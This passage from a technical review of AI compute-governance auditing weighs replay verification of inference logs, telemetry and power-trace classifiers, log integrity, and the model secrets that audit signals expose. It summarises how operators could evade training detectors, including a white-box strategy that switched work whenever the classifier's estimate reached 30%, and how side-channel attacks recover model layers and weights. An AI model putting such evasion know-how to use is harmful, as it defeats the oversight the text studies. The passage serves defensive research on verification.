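Cankaya proposes checking an operator's claims by repeating some of the work. The operator keeps a record of each inference run. The verifier picks some records at random, runs the same model on the same input, and checks whether the results match bit for bit.

Rounding seems to rule out requiring an exact match, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 equals 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) equals 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order of addition can vary between runs, so repeated calculations often differ slightly. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, the operator can hide small changes within the allowed margin of error.

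Cankaya found that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results, even on different cards of the same type, when the GPU type, the model's weights, the way the model was split across GPUs, the software and the batch size all stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, where several threads added to the same number in whatever order they finished.

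The verifier doesn't need a GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on a CPU. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared.

The operator doesn't have to store all those values. It can save a hash of one list of numbers from late in the calculation, such as the last layer's output for the last token, as a fingerprint of everything that led up to it. The verifier then recalculates the hash. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

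P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this gives 96%, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and runs of 6,000 tokens, the check takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 could do that in about an hour at full speed. Cankaya estimates that three large CPUs could do it in a day, but that at least 30 CPUs would be needed if they also had to reproduce the GPU's rounding.

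Base rates matter much less here because an honest operator with complete records should pass every time, whereas the telemetry classifier flags 3% of honest windows. A clerical error, such as logging the wrong software version, could still cause a mismatch, but the verifier can test that explanation by running the other version.

Cankaya tested the method only on inference, and the backward pass in training often adds numbers in an order that varies. Software that fixes the order exists, and Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already prefer it. Extra work in the same batch usually changes the rounding, which would expose an operator who adds undeclared prompts. But during prefill of texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of prompts in the batch did not affect the results, so the method would miss extra prompts.

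The verifier can also only sample from the records that the operator provides. If the GPU does something else between two declared jobs, both will still match perfectly. A power trace could reveal the undeclared work, so each method covers a weakness of the other:

| Claim | Telemetry or a power trace | Repeating a sample |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU was training | Good evidence if honest work rarely looks similar | Not tested for training |
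| The declared model produced these outputs | The model's size fits, at best | Strong evidence for the runs checked |
| The GPU did nothing else | Some evidence, from unexplained power use | Little, except for extra work in the same batch |
| Total compute stayed below a limit | A loose limit, if the readings cover every GPU | Only for work the operator reported |

### Who kept the log

Both methods rely on records made before the dispute. If the operator made them, the inspector needs some assurance that they are genuine. A signature from the chip would help, but the software that analyses the readings also needs protection. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

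Some researchers already take precautions against damaged or mixed-up logs. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) stores hashes of 3,952 files. The analysis software checks the 972 files it needs before it produces any results, and stops if one doesn't match its hash.

Keeping hashes of the log files protects honest researchers from their own mistakes, but an operator who keeps both the files and the hashes can edit a log and calculate a new hash. If the operator sent the auditor a hash at the end of every day, the auditor could detect any later change to that day's log, but the log could already have been false when the operator hashed it.

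Missing readings also need attention because they can be mistaken for real zeros. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* labels every energy value with the method that produced it, and its software never accepts a zero as a measurement, since a broken counter could otherwise make the results look excellent. In an audit, the same fault would make a busy GPU look idle.

Operators' ordinary logs may also lack the necessary detail. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses four weeks of logs from 52 servers with four H100s each. These logs contain one energy reading per minute, which is enough to add up a GPU's energy use and see when it was busy. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs readings every second, and an inspector can't recover readings that were never recorded. An agreement would therefore have to specify in advance what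 operators record, how often, and how long they keep it.

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Kimpson tested logs from a real dispute. They made their own recordings and knew what each GPU had been doing, so their error rates don't include the risk that somebody mislabelled, lost or altered the evidence.

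## Does auditing a GPU expose the secrets of the model on it?

An inspector who reads a GPU's counters or records its power draw collects the same kind of data as an attacker. An operator with nothing to hide about training may still not want a regulator or foreign inspector to learn how its model is built. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks from monitoring, or even the fear of them, could speed up a race between AI developers. They also cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a built-in way for US government agencies to listen to voice messages. It was never widely used, partly because people worried about privacy and leaks.

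### What each signal discloses

Per-kernel counters disclose the most. Wave's solver is designed to find model dimensions that fit the readings, so an auditor who only wants to know whether a model exceeds a size limit also gets good estimates of its hidden size and number of layers. The paper's full title, which sept-usc gives, describes the method as "privacy-preserving". That is fair if it means that the auditor never sees the weights, but the method still recovers the model's dimensions.

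A raw trace from an auditor's current probe closely resembles an attacker's recording, since Maia and colleagues put their sensor on the same kind of cable. Unlike an auditor who watches ordinary traffic, they chose the query, so they knew how many inputs the GPU was processing at once. Their method finds the sequence of layers without this number but needs it to work out the layers' sizes. But an auditor's probe is usually better than their $3 sensor, and Maia and colleagues expect a faster, less noisy sensor to work with smaller batches.

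Telemetry sampled once a second reveals much less, but auditors may want to collect more. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding NVLink traffic to make training harder to disguise. In *NVBleed* (2025), a spy program that monitored a single NVLink connection could infer which of several networks a victim was training on two, four or eight GPUs. The networks were small and learned to recognise handwritten digits, and one of the paper's attacks works only if the driver allows access to performance counters. Still, an auditor who collects NVLink readings to catch disguised training would get the same information about honest customers.

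### Is telemetry "privacy-preserving"?

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine signals privacy-preserving because the monitor has no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers). *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* also calls telemetry privacy-preserving. Both papers are right that the monitor doesn't read this information, but neither reports a test of what someone could infer from the signals it does read.

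A rough calculation supports the claim for a model's weights. Nine 16-bit readings a second come to 144 bits a second. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example has 112 billion bits of weights, so copying them would take 25 years of telemetry, even if the readings contained nothing else. A probe that takes 38,000 16-bit samples a second could in principle carry that much data in about two days, so the calculation doesn't rule out copying the weights with a probe.

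The calculation doesn't rule out leaks of shorter secrets, such as prompts. A 2,000-token prompt contains at most about 30,000 bits, as much data as three and a half minutes of telemetry. But the GPU can process the whole prompt and generate many tokens between two readings, and no published method recovers text from such averaged readings.

The claim is much weaker for hyperparameters. Chaudhuri and colleagues identified model families, and in some tests the number of layers, from power and temperature readings taken about seven times a second. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* used seven signals, recorded about nine times a second, most of which Rahman and Tajdari also collect. The best classifier was 93% accurate at identifying which of 26 architectures was running from one minute of readings in the middle of a training job. The same classifier was 82% accurate on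 the first minute of a job, possibly because loading data produces similar readings for every model.

That classifier didn't use the order of the readings, but reduced each minute to 28 numbers that describe how strongly each signal varies and how pairs of signals vary together. Slower sampling should change these numbers fairly little, although nobody has published this test at one reading a second. The 93% may be too high for new jobs, because the data contains several recordings of some jobs, one per GPU, and these may have been split between the training and test sets. All 26 architectures were also in the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle unfamiliar designs.

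Memory use could reveal more than any other signal, because it can indicate a model's size. An auditor could hide the size by rounding the reading or leaving it out, but Rahman and Tajdari added features based on the growth in memory use specifically to catch white-box disguises. It is not known how much worse detection would be without those features.

Telemetry also reveals when a company trains and how busy its services are, which would be useful to a competitor. NVIDIA advised Chaudhuri and colleagues to disable telemetry for sensitive uses, so it is hard to call telemetry privacy-preserving without qualification.

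### The detail an audit needs and the detail an attack needs

An auditor could try to record enough detail to recognise training but too little to recover the model. These are the sampling rates at which published methods worked:

| Study | Goal | Samples per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Detect training | 1 | 98.2% of windows correct |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Identify the model family | About 7 | 89% correct |
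| *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* | Identify the architecture | About 9 | Up to 93% correct |
| Xiao and colleagues | Recover the layers | 10,000, after averaging | 97.6% of time steps correct |
| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Detect training | 38,000 | 94.6% of traces correct |
| Maia and colleagues | Recover the layers | 47,000 | 96.8% of readings correct |
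| Horvath and colleagues, a metre away | Recover weights | 4 million | One weight of three, with seven others known |
| Horvath and colleagues, beside the chip | Recover weights | 20 billion | All 288 weights of a small layer |

The table shows no sampling rate that is high enough for auditing but too low to expose a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost only two percentage points of accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 samples a second, but that is still almost four times the rate of the averaged signal that Xiao and colleagues used to recover layers.

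An auditor could probably sample much more slowly. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, at least 98.5% of the signal's power was below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differed most below 200 Hz. Capturing frequencies up to 200 Hz takes little more than 400 samples a second. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test their detector at such a low rate.

Even 400 samples a second might reveal the number of layers, because training spends longer on each layer than inference on a short prompt does. Gargiulo and Kulp mostly trained on batches of eight 512-token texts. At 40% of an H100's full speed, the example model's backward pass on such a batch would take about 8 ms per layer. If the current dips between layers, the dips would recur about 120 times a second, which is within the frequency range that the auditor needs.

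Nobody knows whether any sampling rate reveals training without revealing the architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, so other researchers could start by checking whether a classifier can tell the 17 models apart at each rate.

The auditor's reduced rate of 38,000 samples a second looks far below what an attack on the weights needs. BarraCUDA needed at least 5 billion samples a second, about 130,000 times as many. At the auditor's rate, one sample would cover about 24,000 clock cycles of the GPU in *Kraken*, which ran at 920 MHz. If the noise in each cycle is independent, averaging over n cycles divides the correlation by √n and multiplies the number of traces needed by n. Starting from 300,000 traces, the higher of the two averages in *Kraken*, the attack would then need about 7 billion traces, or about ten years of recording at 2 million a day. This estimate is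 for a chip with eight SMs and a probe right next to it. A probe on the power cable of a large GPU would pick up far more noise.

But the sampling rate alone isn't a reliable measure of safety. In their test from a metre away, Horvath and colleagues took only 4 million samples a second, fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp took in their original recordings. Horvath's team tuned their radio to 2,565 MHz, the GPU's standard boost clock, and the radio shifted the signal down to a low frequency before sampling it. A current probe that responds only up to 30 MHz can't pick up that signal. Neither BarraCUDA nor *Kraken* used a probe on the power cable, so the size of the gap for such a probe is an estimate.

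An auditor would also have more time than attackers do. The example model can perform 2 million decode steps in two and a half hours, and an auditor might record for months. But correlation attacks require the inputs, which the auditor lacks. An auditor who received records of the prompts, as in Cankaya's proposal to repeat a sample of the work, would have both the time and the inputs. The two checks should therefore send their data to different places.

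### Ways to release less

The auditor's equipment could classify the signal on the spot and release only a verdict. One yes-or-no answer every five seconds is about 2 kilobytes a day, compared with 6.6 gigabytes for a trace with 38,000 samples a second. Even if the equipment were rigged to leak weights through every verdict, copying the example model would take almost 18,000 years. Leaking which of 90 known architectures was running would take only seven verdicts, though these would often have to be false. If the equipment released only one summary verdict a day, that leak would take a week.

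Verdicts can also leak information if the auditor chooses the questions. If Wave's solver returned only "yes" or "no" to "does the model have at least M parameters?", an auditor could vary M to repeatedly halve the range of possible sizes. If the readings were precise enough, seven answers would determine a size between 1 billion and 1,000 billion parameters to within about 10%. To prevent this, an agreement would have to fix M in advance.

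An operator also has trouble disputing an alarm if the auditor reports only a verdict. Most alarms could be false, and the operator needs the recording to show that one came from an unusual but permitted job. Deleting the raw traces makes disputes even harder, and the operator can't easily check that the auditor deleted them. Keeping only summary statistics does little to protect the model's secrets, since 28 of them were enough to identify architectures in the Supercloud data.

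One compromise would be to seal the recording, give the other side only its hash, and open it only after an alarm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes something similar for a data centre's network traffic. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world hash the data that passes through them. The auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and a privacy-preserving facility checks it. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but both must trust the facility. The devices also can't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the data centre.

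Another option is to process the readings inside an attested enclave, a protected area of a chip that can prove which program it is running. Rahman and Tajdari want the monitor to read the counters through such an enclave or verified firmware, and sign what it sends. The auditor would then receive only what the agreed program releases.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it keeps secrets. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that software can destroy confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption, by sending all its data to another server. Both sides therefore have to inspect the code. They also have to trust the chip, and Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit.

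Enclaves can leak too, and Hornetz and colleagues note that application developers usually have to deal with side channels in the processor. An operator might learn how the classifier reaches its verdicts by watching which parts of its memory the monitor reads. O'Gara and colleagues add that some checks might need access to the GPU's memory as well as its counters, and that more access raises the risk of leaks.

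Both sides could also inspect the probe. Inspectors might bring several identical probes, let the operator take one apart, and install another chosen at random. An electrical filter that blocks high frequencies would be easier to check than software meant to discard them. But an operator who can also inspect the classifier can practise evading it. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, white-box strategies, which use access to the classifier, evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. One such strategy ran a copy of the classifier during training and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. An agreement could let the operator inspect everything up to the filter but not the classifier, though the operator would then have to trust the limit on what the classifier can send out.

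O'Gara and colleagues also consider chips that enforce the rules themselves and report nothing. Such chips would disclose the least, but a false alarm would stop an honest customer's work instead of starting an inquiry.

### When confidential computing hides the counters

Asad and Grunseid found that the profiler Nsight Systems doesn't record kernels in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Wave uses a different profiler, Nsight Compute, but its per-kernel readings reveal at least as much, so there is the same reason to withhold them.

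How serious the conflict is depends on who owns the model. A developer that runs its own model on its own GPUs could turn off confidential mode for an audit without exposing anything to third parties other than the auditor. When a customer rents GPUs, the mode protects the customer's model from the cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the provider to check what its customers are doing, but any counters the provider can read would weaken that protection.

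The auditor's software could instead run inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, where it wouldn't need to pass readings to the provider. Tinfoil (2026) describes running an audit tool this way for the think tank Pour Demain, though the company sells confidential computing and so has an interest in a good result. The tool uses hooks, small pieces of code attached to chosen layers of a model. According to Tinfoil, the hooks themselves reduced speed by a few percentage points at most. It says confidential mode slowed the tool down mainly because the tool's software launched each kernel separately, and it suggests doing this only for the layers with hooks. A tool inside one virtual machine can't monitor other machines, and the customer has to agree to run it.

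If attestation showed that a machine could run only an approved inference program, the auditor might not need counters. Gloria Z suggests that such a program could also enforce safety filters and keep audit logs without anyone collecting users' conversations. Companies that sell private AI services already have a commercial reason to build parts of this system, because their customers want proof. But frontier models are too large for a single enclave, and companies don't want to publish the techniques in their software. The auditor would also depend entirely on the attestation, which TEE.fail showed how to forge.

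A future GPU could keep its detailed counters private and release only a signed total of its operations, which would reveal the customer's total use but not the sizes of individual matrices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that major chip design changes could take several years to reach production, while manufacturers keep selling chips without them.

A current probe should still work when the GPU is in confidential mode, so the mode can't hide the model's architecture from anyone who has the recording. A cloud provider could already install its own probe, so an auditor's probe would give only the auditor a new way to spy. The customer's protection would then depend on the filter and on the rules for releasing data.
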